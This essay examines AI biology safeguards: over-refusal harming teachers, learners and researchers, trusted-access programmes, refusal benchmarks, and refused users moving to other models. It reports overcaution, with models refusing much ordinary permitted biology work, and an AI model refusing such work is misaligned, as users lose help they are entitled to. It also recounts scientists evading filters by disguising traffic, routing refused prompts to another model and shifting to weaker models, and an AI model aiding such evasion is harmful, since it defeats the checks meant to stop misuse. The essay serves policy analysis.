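A biology teacher preparing tomorrow's lesson on how viruses enter cells already knows the material and wants a worksheet, a short quiz and an easier version for pupils who are struggling. If an AI model refuses to help, the class will still get its lesson, but the teacher loses time. According to the Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025), teachers who use AI at least weekly estimate that it saves them 5.9 hours a week, or about 70 minutes per working day. Replacing one blocked worksheet would take only part of that time, but the teacher may have to do it late the night before the lesson.

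Reliability also matters more to teachers, because a mistake in a fallback model's worksheet reaches a whole class. A biology teacher will probably spot a mistake in a biology worksheet, but a physics teacher covering the lesson might not. Teachers may also not know how to interpret a policy warning. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman) reports from a survey in early 2026 that only 18% of US teachers had received formal guidance from school administrators on using AI.

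A retired electrician reading about bird flu, for example, can learn about receptors from a free encyclopaedia. It may even mention that bird flu viruses usually attach best to a kind of receptor that is scarce in the human nose and throat. The answers to harder questions, such as whether a mutation in the news makes any difference, may be in research papers that are written for specialists and sometimes cost money to read. A chatbot can explain a paper in plain language and then explain it again, but the filter is also most likely to block these harder questions.

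Someone learning on their own has no teacher to ask and no colleague to tell them the refusal was a mistake. If a weaker model answers, they can't easily check the answer. They are probably more likely than students or teachers to drop the question, and no school or employer would notice if they did.

### Textbooks and search engines

People learned biology long before chatbots existed, and a refusal mostly does little harm to a student with a textbook question and a decent school. The PISA results fit this view. Students who used AI for specific tasks, such as summarising texts or drafting, scored about 20 points lower in science than students who didn't, which the OECD equates to about a year of schooling. Students who used chatbots weekly for learning in general did about as well as those who never used them. These are correlations, and struggling students may turn to AI more often, but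 the results don't suggest that students need a chatbot to do well in science.

The objection is weaker when the question is about the learner's own thinking. A textbook that explains how viruses enter cells can't find the mistake in a pupil's explanation. A teacher who finds ten worksheets with a search engine still has to adapt one for tomorrow's class. For the retired electrician, the alternatives answer only the first few questions. They also help only people who use them, and nobody knows how many of the users in Kireyev's data who left after a refusal looked anywhere else.

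If the objection is right about a particular question, there is also less reason to refuse it. When a library book explains how viruses enter cells, an AI model's explanation gives a malicious person almost no extra help. Anthropic blocked questions like this only because they fell within its classifier's safety margin. The safety case for refusing is stronger for questions that books answer badly, such as what a particular mutation does, but those refusals also hurt self-taught learners most.

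## Who can get the restrictions lifted, and who is left out?

If an AI model keeps refusing a professional virologist's work, the virologist's employer may be able to ask the provider to lift the restriction. Under this arrangement, called trusted access, the provider vets a user or an organisation and then relaxes its safeguards for them. The refusals are then only a temporary nuisance for a vetted organisation, but they continue for everyone else, including the retired electrician, who lacks this option.

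Applying to have restrictions lifted can be a much greater burden for a small lab than for a large institute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a biologist loses ten minutes to each refusal and gets 20 refusals a month, which adds up to 40 hours a year. An institute with 50 such biologists spends 100 hours of staff time on an application, or two hours per biologist, and most of the refusals stop. In a lab of two, the same application takes 50 hours per biologist, more than each loses to refusals in a year, so the lab may reasonably decide not to apply. A biologist who can't apply at all keeps losing 40 hours a year.

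### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's main programme covers its ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both the application form and the contract, and it is for organisations only. An applicant needs:

- a verifiable identity and a verifiable affiliation with the organisation
- authority to apply on the organisation's behalf
- a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission
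- willingness to supply more documents whenever OpenAI asks for them

A scientist can fill in the form but has to confirm that the organisation has given all its internal approvals. At most universities that probably means approval from the legal office, because the form commits the whole institution to a contract.

The contract also covers the organisation's internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for misuse by the organisation's own staff. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

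OpenAI approves a wide range of uses, but the range of likely applicants is much narrower. The approved uses include vaccine development, public health, data analysis, regulatory work and "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a university could ask for access for a virology course. A secondary school could try too, though few schools have anyone whose job is to monitor insider threats. A freelance researcher could register a company, but someone working alone can't divide duties between different people.

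GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI describes as its most capable model for life-science research, is a limited research preview for institutions and has stricter rules. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the research must have a clear public benefit, and the institution must have the kind of security systems large companies use. The institution may give access only to people with a defined and approved need, and must withdraw it promptly when the need ends. After submitting the form, the applicant has their government ID checked and supplies basic business information.

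A third route is OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They request an application through their account representative, and a researcher with a personal subscription doesn't have one. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers linked to weaponisation or other acute risks. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

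None of the three accepts a person who applies alone.

### Anthropic's programme

In late August 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to let life-science professionals use Mythos, the restricted version of Fable, for research. It said it had enrolled the first participants. Other biology and chemistry professionals would remain limited to the weaker Opus models for now.

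The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program has two kinds of grant, Standard Use and High-risk Use. In September it was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Anthropic reportedly started with teams and institutions and planned to add individual plans later, but it doesn't appear to have opened the programme to individuals by early December.

If it does, Anthropic would be offering something that OpenAI doesn't. But a programme that admits individuals and requires a laboratory's biosafety paperwork would still exclude most of the people left out so far.

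Neither company appears to publish how many organisations it has approved or rejected, or how long applicants wait. Readers can therefore learn from the published terms who may apply, but little about who is approved.

### Cheaper seats with the same filters

Both companies also run schemes that make their models free or cheaper for scientists. These schemes involve some of the same checks as trusted access, but they change only the price.

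Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) saves a biology professor money but doesn't change the filter on their requests. The plan opened with 10,000 places. Standard seats are free for a year, and seats with higher usage limits cost $15 a month. The head of a research group at an accredited university or nonprofit institute must apply, and can then add up to 24 others, including graduate students. For-profit companies can't join. A lab can lose the discount if it doesn't use Claude for 90 days, and requests that Claude declines don't count as use. This should rarely affect biology labs, because Opus normally answers flagged requests.

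Anthropic also gives away usage credits through its AI for Science programme, up to $50,000 per project. The August announcement invited any researcher to apply, but Anthropic tells applicants that it judges them partly on their credentials and their attachment to a research institution. It also screens projects for biosecurity risks. Passing that screening doesn't give researchers access to restricted models, because Anthropic says the programme is too large for it to offer nonpublic models. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced 20 partners in October, which makes more credits available, but again through organisations.

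OpenAI's version comes closest to vetting individuals. Since 23 November, its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* has offered free access for up to a year to university faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in their field in the past three years. Biology is an eligible field. Researchers apply personally, without their university's signature, and each gets three seats, two of which can go to collaborators from academic institutions. The offer does not relax the biology safeguards.

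The table combines these terms. Every "yes" depends on the provider's approval, and on living in a country where it offers its services.

| User | Can the biology restrictions be lifted? | Can the price be lowered? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist at a drug company | Yes, if the company applies or is invited | Not through the academic schemes |
| Scientist at a university that takes part in trusted access | Yes | Yes |
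| Faculty member whose university doesn't take part | No | Yes |
| Doctoral student | Only through the university | Only by joining a lab's plan or a colleague's free seats |
| Biology teacher or school pupil | In principle, if the school could meet OpenAI's terms | Not through these schemes |
| Independent researcher or learner | Not with OpenAI; Anthropic reportedly plans individual access | Probably not |

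As the third row shows, a professor can qualify for free seats and still have no way to ask for the filter to be relaxed, because the university hasn't signed an agreement.

### Complaints on OpenAI's forum

Several people in roughly that position have written on OpenAI's user forum about how the eligibility rules look to them. Their posts can't show how common the problem is, because they chose to write out of annoyance and nobody has checked their credentials.

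The thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* begins with an academic who had left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running overnight before a deadline in August. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. The academic had subscribed for about three years and used OpenAI's tools for genomics, teaching and planning laboratory work. The post argues that tying access to selected institutions would hurt scientists in Brazil and other countries where computing, specialised software and laboratory supplies are already harder to get.

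A virologist in Taiwan replied that their university had no institutional account and no budget for one, so they paid for a personal subscription. OpenAI's automated help kept advising them to set up an organisational workspace and apply. One of their blocked questions was whether cells infected with an enterovirus, one of a common group of gut viruses, become more or less acidic inside as the virus replicates. The virologist suspected that the words "virus" and "replication" had triggered the filter, which would fit LatchBio's conclusion that the filters react to surface wording.

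A doctoral student in the United States, who had worked in immunology for five years, used a personal account that the department paid for. OpenAI had already seen the student's ID, but the filters still interfered with about half of the student's work. The student couldn't understand why individuals weren't allowed to apply to have them lifted. Another user tried unsuccessfully to register as an individual researcher after failing to get a finished manuscript proofread.

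In July, csernab wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* of having the impression that trusted access was available only in the United States, or was hard for individuals to get. OpenAI's terms don't mention a US-only rule. Access was hard for individuals to get, though, and the replies were mainly links to the form for organisations.

Most of these people belong to an institution. The Taiwanese virologist has a university, and the American student has a department that pays the bill. But they lack an institution that has bought the right kind of account and is willing to accept the legal terms. One poster claims that paying for a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences. The poster gives no figures, and nobody appears to have counted, but if the claim is even roughly true, trusted access leaves out a large part of the profession as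 well as amateurs. Some posters also mention changing tools.

### Why providers vet institutions

The companies have sensible reasons for dealing with organisations. The first is that a provider can cover hundreds of scientists by checking one university, while checking them individually would mean reading hundreds of applications from countries with different documents and qualifications.

People at an institution also know things about their colleagues that a provider can't easily find out, such as who they are, what they are supposed to be working on and, usually, when they leave. OpenAI's requirement that a named person oversee access makes use of this knowledge. If a postdoc working on plant genetics starts asking about airborne transmission of flu, a colleague is better able than OpenAI to recognize that this is odd.

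An indemnity gives a university a reason to supervise its users, because the university would have to pay if they broke the terms and somebody sued. The same promise from a doctoral student would be worth almost nothing after a serious accident. But OpenAI drops the indemnity for government bodies that cannot legally give one, which weakens this argument. It evidently thinks other assurances can be enough when the customer is a public agency.

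These are good reasons to trust an institution's users more than anonymous ones, but they don't show that a person without a signed-up institution is dangerous. A virologist whose university has no budget for a business account can be just as careful as one whose university has an account. The rules exclude such people because OpenAI can't easily tell them apart from the people it is worried about.

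### Scientists in Anthropic's misuse report

A second weakness of relying on affiliation is that people at real institutions can do alarming work. The best public evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, the countries and most technical details, and it doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times) that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate.

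All five cases were linked to an institution or a state research programme. In one, somebody asked for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants planned to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade immunity, then build them into live virus. They appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and the subject and the institute together prompted an investigation.

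The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its traffic as American, and its developers built their own fallback, which sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days.

In another case, a researcher in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The planned work included engineering mutations linked to airborne spread. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

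The filters did less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A state-supported researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules for designing painkillers that could also have been used to design paralysing agents. The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

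An affiliation check alone would have done little to stop these scientists. Several could have named a real employer and shown that the project fitted its mission. Internal controls like those OpenAI requires are designed to catch an employee who acts without the institution's knowledge, but the toxin researcher was reporting to the programme. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An employee who believed this and worked at a reputable-looking institute could have passed an interview without lying.

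Knowing the institution did help. Anthropic looked harder at the chikungunya application because the military institute was involved, so an affiliation can count against someone as well as for them. But it is weak evidence against them too. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

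The five cases aren't a fair test of trusted access, because none of the scientists went through it. They used resellers, disguised connections and throwaway email addresses, mostly to get round Anthropic's ban on their regions. A vetting programme would have made them say who they were, and Anthropic could have turned them down. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, so the absence of lone amateurs doesn't prove that lone amateurs are harmless. Harmless scientists in the banned regions can't apply for trusted access at all.

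Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities, since a classifier can't determine intent in technical dual-use work. Each message in the bird flu case might have looked like routine science, but weeks of messages from one researcher, taken together, revealed the plan. This evidence supports a somewhat narrower conclusion than Anthropic's, that a provider needs to know who is behind an account and keep records of what they ask in order to detect such a pattern. An individual could agree to both without an employer.

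### Publications and identity checks

The American doctoral student proposed a similar system, in which OpenAI would run a background check once a year, ask for evidence of work in biology such as transcripts or grant numbers, look up the applicant's publications and send a questionnaire. The student admitted that background checks would be easiest for US citizens, which would not help the virologist in Taiwan.

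OpenAI already does some of these checks for other purposes. It verifies a government ID when an institution applies for GPT-Rosalind, and it looks at publication records before giving academics free seats. So individual checks are feasible, at least for people with published work. However, giving a free seat to the wrong person is less serious than lifting restrictions for the wrong person, because OpenAI loses only a subscription fee.

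A publication record is good evidence that somebody is a scientist, but it does little to show that they are safe. The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and some may well have published many papers. Skill in virology also makes a malicious person more dangerous. Requiring publications would exclude students, teachers and self-taught learners, who mostly ask easier questions and are less able to misuse the answers. It would also exclude the many new doctoral students who have no papers yet.

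An identity check doesn't show whether someone is competent or well-intentioned, but it makes a ban harder to evade. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned by registering new accounts under new identities. Requiring a real person's passport for each account would have made that harder, though not impossible, since criminals trade in stolen documents and resellers can rent out verified accounts. Nearly everyone can also complete an identity check, including the retired electrician.

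Neither check replaces having colleagues nearby or the university's money. A provider could compensate by giving verified individuals less access than it gives institutions. For example, it could help them with questions about the acidity of infected cells but not with engineering a virus. Anthropic grants access at two levels, which suggests that access needn't be all or nothing. Whether providers should open trusted access to individuals depends on what the current rules achieve, including where the users they exclude go instead.

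### Stating a legitimate purpose

Someone who can't apply can still give context in the prompt. A biologist might write that the question is for a university course or that the laboratory has approval for the work. The most direct test of whether this helps comes from cybersecurity, where protective and harmful work also share a vocabulary.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from defenders in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers ran the requests on three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and counted 291 refusals (12.2%).

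The models refused more often when students mentioned their authorisation. They refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or the name of the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Among requests containing a word associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those with a statement of authorisation and 28.7% of those without one.

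One explanation is that students mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that sounded bad. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite these requests without the mention of authorisation, keeping the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers, or that an explicit justification marks the request as sensitive.

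The effect is less certain than it looks. The published percentages imply that only about 110 to 140 requests contained a statement of authorisation, so the 21.8% is based on roughly 25 to 30 refusals. The 50.0% appears to be based on about five refusals out of ten. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting refused requests but don't report resending them unchanged. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes.

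The researchers also detected refusals automatically, by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "could be misused for". Three of them checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic method flagged 50%. The two methods reportedly agreed on 80% of the replies, so about 35 of the 100 flagged replies weren't refusals in the three researchers' judgement, and the automatic method missed about five that were. Some of the wrongly flagged replies were probably answers with a warning attached, and a model might well add more warnings when a user mentions authorisation.

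In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a plainer account of the same work, Campbell (2026) notes that models seemed slightly more willing to help when a student described damage that had already happened. This benefit disappeared once the request included attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

The study is still reasonable evidence that a bare claim of authorisation didn't help with those models, even if it is weak evidence that the claim did harm. Newer models may handle context better, and biology filters are separate systems trained on different material. The nearest biological comparison is the rare disease test by Okonkwo and colleagues, but their second prompt both dropped the clinical role and simplified the wording, so the test can't show whether the role made a difference.

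It is reasonable for models to give such claims little weight, since anyone can type "I am a virologist". The ID checks and contracts of trusted access are meant to make the claims hard to fake, so that they become useful evidence. The virologist in Taiwan could truthfully make the claim but had no way to get OpenAI to check it.

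## Why would it matter if refused users went elsewhere?

The virologist in Taiwan can't apply to have OpenAI's restrictions lifted, but can open another chatbot within a minute or run a downloaded model on a laboratory computer. Displacement happens when a user leaves a model because it refused and turns to a less safeguarded tool, meaning one with weaker refusals, filters or monitoring. If strict filters cause a lot of displacement, they may protect the public less than their refusal rates suggest.

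### The displacement argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A model refuses a harmless request.
2. The user leaves because of the refusal.
3. The user chooses a less safeguarded tool.
4. Someone is worse off as a result.

All four conditions have to hold. If a user switches to an equally careful model, or was leaving anyway to save money, the refusal didn't push them to a less safeguarded tool. Even when a refusal does, the user's move may harm nobody.

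Few writers set out the whole argument. Ben Pouladian, an investor who writes about AI and semiconductors, comes close in an essay about Claude's refusals in July 2026, which kept interrupting work on a primer about genomics and drug discovery. Pouladian kept paying for Claude, but argues that a filter that reads only text can't tell a defender from an attacker, so it turns away people doing protective work, who then fall back on open-weight models. The essay's main example comes from cybersecurity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to investigate a security incident because no closed model would help. Pouladian admits that this account is second-hand, that the team may have wanted speed or confidentiality, and that the open model can't tell defenders from attackers either, so it helps both.

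In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to laboratories that use an AI model to run a chain of protein-design programs. One refusal stops the whole chain, so these laboratories have a strong reason to choose a model that rarely refuses. Some of the models that refuse least also answer clearly harmful requests, so a scientist who only wants to avoid interruptions may choose a model with few safeguards.

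Biosecurity researchers are more worried about malicious users. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe "model shopping", in which someone with a dangerous question tries different models until one answers. This requires only knowing which models exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are free to download. That may be true, but reducing false positives wouldn't keep malicious users from shopping around, because they have a reason to leave even if the filter never makes a mistake.

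### What else a refused user can do

Many refused users have easier options than finding a less safeguarded model. They can rephrase the question, accept the fallback, look the answer up, try another model with strong safeguards, or give up.

Rephrasing a refused question may not work. Doctors' questions about rare diseases mostly failed on Fable 5 even in plainer words. Weidener and colleagues found that an official-sounding context didn't help much with Claude either. They ran 36 protein-design prompts on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different background instructions, one of which described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. Both models refused all the prompts that involved dangerous organisms or toxins, regardless of the instructions.

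A user who accepts the fallback stays with a careful provider. Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 at launch, refused about 95% of the dangerous prompts in the tests by Marshall and colleagues. So fallbacks probably reduce the number of users who go elsewhere, at least in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who get a plain refusal through the programming interface have more reason to leave.

Switching to a search engine or textbook doesn't count as displacement here, because the material found there is already public. Search engines and textbooks also can't help a researcher who needs a model to analyse a data file.

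Another well-guarded model can be a good option, although it may refuse the same request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which reports LatchBio's test of routine tasks and disguised hazardous ones, used only closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All four companies run their own filters, and every combination tested refused some of the routine tasks. An unsigned guide, *A data brief on frontier LLMs and biosafety*, is meant to save scientists from having to search for a suitable model themselves. It compares models on price, speed, reasoning and how well they answer 15 laboratory questions that drew refusals in real use.

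Some users appear to give up after a refusal, judging by Kireyev's chat logs. That may be the worst outcome for them, but it doesn't increase the use of less safeguarded tools.

### Counting displaced requests

The number of displaced requests is N × f × s × w, where:

- N is the number of harmless requests
- f is the share of them that the model refuses
- s is the share of refused users who leave because of the refusal
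- w is the share of leavers who choose a less safeguarded tool

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider receives 1,000,000 harmless biology requests a month and refuses 5% of them, or 50,000. If users take 20% of the refused requests elsewhere, that is 10,000 requests. If 25% of those go to a less safeguarded tool, that tool receives 2,500 requests a month because of refusals.

In August, Anthropic reported an 85% drop in biology fallbacks. The same drop in f, from 5% to 0.75%, would reduce the count from 2,500 to 375 if nothing else changed. But s and w would probably rise, because a larger share of the people still refused are professionals, who need an answer for their work and know more about other models. If s rose to 40% and w to 50% (also invented figures), the count would be 1,500, so an 85% cut in refusals would reduce displacement by only 40%.

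Automated research probably has a higher s than chat, because small refusal rates compound over many steps. If a model has an independent 5% chance of refusing each step of a ten-step job, the job finishes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A laboratory might tolerate a chatbot that refuses one question in 20, but not an automated system that fails to finish four jobs in ten.

The formula also leaves out the later requests of users who leave for good, many of which the first model would have answered. If the 2,500 displaced requests came from 2,500 people who each sent another 30 requests a month to the new tool, the first provider would lose a further 75,000 requests a month.

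The value of w depends heavily on which tools count as less safeguarded. Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than almost every other model in the tests described below, so if any less strict model counts, nearly every move away from it is a move to a less safeguarded tool, and w would be close to 100%. A more useful definition separates models that still refuse clearly harmful requests, on a monitored service, from models that don't. The invented 25% makes sense only under this narrower definition.

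None of the sources gives measured values for s and w among people whose science questions were refused. The formula still shows that a high refusal rate alone does not establish displacement. With f at 5%, for example, displacement is zero if every refused user accepts the fallback.

### Who could be worse off

Users who go elsewhere may get worse answers, depending on what they would have received by staying. In the Claude app, that is usually an answer from Opus, so someone who leaves for a weak open-weight model probably gets a worse answer. A developer who would otherwise get only an error message benefits from almost any competent answer. Some people may even get better answers elsewhere, since LatchBio found that Gemini 4 Carbon passed more tasks on respiratory viruses than Fable 5.2 did.

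The first provider can also no longer see what the user does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that open-weight models generally cannot be monitored centrally, and that users can easily switch off the safety tools supplied with them. Pouladian quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people can run copies "on private systems beyond monitoring". Monitoring matters because Anthropic needed weeks of messages to recognise the plan in its bird flu case. But people can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which may keep records and apply its own rules.

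Losing harmless users doesn't weaken detection of misuse much, because their records contain none. It may make false positives harder to fix, because Anthropic asks users for feedback on its safeguards and a biologist who has left is unlikely to send any.

Finally, careful providers could lose market share. If customers reward companies that refuse less, those companies will have more money for the next model and less reason to pay for safeguards. Some evidence suggests that filters affect people's choices. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves, reports that members criticised the "paternalistic" filters of closed models. They also valued low running costs and reliability, and they used uncensored models for things like horror stories and erotic role-play. These uses are very different from laboratory science, and the members conceded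 that closed models were generally more capable.

Price may matter more to businesses than refusals do. Pouladian thinks start-ups need open-weight models mainly because closed ones cost too much. In the invented example, the 2,500 displaced requests are only 0.25% of the provider's harmless biology traffic, which is a fraction of its business. The provider's loss would become serious only if whole laboratories or companies moved all their work because of biology refusals.

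### Harmless users and malicious users

An obvious objection is that a harmless user endangers nobody by using an open-weight model. If a zebrafish biologist asks a permissive model how fins regenerate, the answer can't help anyone build a weapon, even if the same model would also answer a dangerous question.

The objection is right about individuals, so any danger to others has to be indirect. For example, harmless users could create demand for models with no safeguards, which malicious people could then use too. But this demand already exists. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions thousands of text models that people have altered to disable safeguards, and reports more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A few thousand displaced biologists would hardly change what a malicious person can find. According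 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users also lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so most displaced biologists would presumably run the model as published.

Harmless users switching to other tools becomes a public safety problem only if enough of them switch to change which companies succeed or which models people build. If fewer switch, it mainly affects the users themselves.

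When a malicious user leaves, however, the move may be good for safety. If the best model refuses and the next one is less capable, the person gets less help. Anthropic's fallback relies on the same reasoning. The researcher in the bird flu case got mostly clerical help from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Marshall and colleagues found that these two models are also less guarded, with Sonnet 4 refusing 28.1% of dangerous prompts and Haiku 4.5 refusing 41.1%, compared with about 95% for Opus 4.8. A user can therefore move to a less safeguarded model without leaving Anthropic.

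That outcome was unusually favourable for Anthropic, which gave weaker help and kept the records. A user who switches to an open-weight model on a private computer may also get weaker help, but no provider monitors the use. Whether the switch improves safety depends on how much weaker the model is and how likely the first provider was to detect misuse. If the open-weight model is nearly as good, the refusal does little except remove the chance of detection.

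### RefusalBench

RefusalBench shows how differently models treat the same biology requests. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, in which the protein-design task stays the same and the target changes. In one set, each prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human receptor in the benign prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline prompt, and a toxin made by staphylococcus bacteria in the dual-use prompt.

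In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran each prompt five times on 19 models. They also wrote 15 positive controls, which are openly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse. On the 141 main prompts, the strict refusal rate, which counts responses that declined or deflected the request, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table lists ten of the models.

| Model | Weights | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Positive controls refused |
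|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 32.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 0.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
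| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each refused only one of 75 attempts at the positive controls, the requests that models should refuse. A refused user who switches to one of these models is clearly moving to a less safeguarded tool.

Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised nearly all the positive controls and rarely refused benign work. A drug designer working on a human protein could have switched from Claude to either model without giving up basic safeguards.

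Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after adjusting for the task and the risk level. The analysis included only 18 models, so the plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78 times. They found no comparable pattern among the other companies. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which suggests that a filter produced many of them.

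The provider's home region did not predict refusal (p = 0.393). Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and DeepSeek are both Asian companies, and their models were near opposite ends of the ranking. But the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, because it included 11 American models, six Asian ones and only one European one.

A company's models can also refuse many more requests without becoming measurably safer. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate for benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. The rate for dual-use prompts couldn't rise because it was already 100%. The additional refusals affected people designing proteins for ordinary human targets.

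Weidener and colleagues also score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 has the highest score, 0.787 out of a possible 1, and Kimi K2.6 scores only 0.038 because it refused almost everything. But models score higher for refusing dual-use prompts, which describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might become an antidote, so a model that helps design one may be behaving well. The positive controls are therefore better evidence of poor safeguards.

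All the prompts are about protein design, so the results apply to professionals, not pupils. The models also predate Fable 5.

### BioTIER

BioTIER has more prompts and more models. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. The dangerous prompts cover subjects such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and dual-use research that vetted scientists might need. The harmless ones include safe questions about sensitive subjects. Marshall and colleagues ran all the prompts ten times on 52 models between April and July 2026.

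Refusal of the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most guarded models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. Their mistaken refusals were concentrated on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. If Claude refuses such a question, the user could get an answer from most other models, many of which would also answer dangerous questions.

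Safer models don't always refuse more harmless questions. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% in the earlier run, and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Over the same period, the share of dangerous prompts refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. An alternative that was well safeguarded in the spring may therefore be less so by the summer, even under the same model name.

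Trying several models was almost unnecessary. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Most models answered every prompt on one dangerous subject, which Marshall and colleagues don't name, and the best Claude models answered most of them. A malicious user would gain little by leaving Claude for help with that subject.

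In these figures, any substantive reply counts as an answer, even if it is wrong. They therefore show what DeepSeek-V3.1 will discuss, but not what it could help somebody do.

### Open-weight doesn't mean unguarded

Refused users can end up with a less safeguarded tool even when they switch between closed models, and a move to an open-weight model isn't always displacement. Amazon Nova Pro is closed and refused fewer than one in ten of RefusalBench's positive controls, while the open-weight Nemotron 3 Super refused nearly nine in ten.

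Newer open-weight models vary just as much in how often they refuse dangerous prompts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, gives BioTIER results for 13 open-weight models. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. All 13 models, including the three that refused most of the dangerous prompts, answered at least 97% of the harmless biology prompts.

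The figure for gpt-oss-120b is 14 points higher than the one Marshall and colleagues published. Reflection AI used different models to judge the answers, which could explain part of the gap, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

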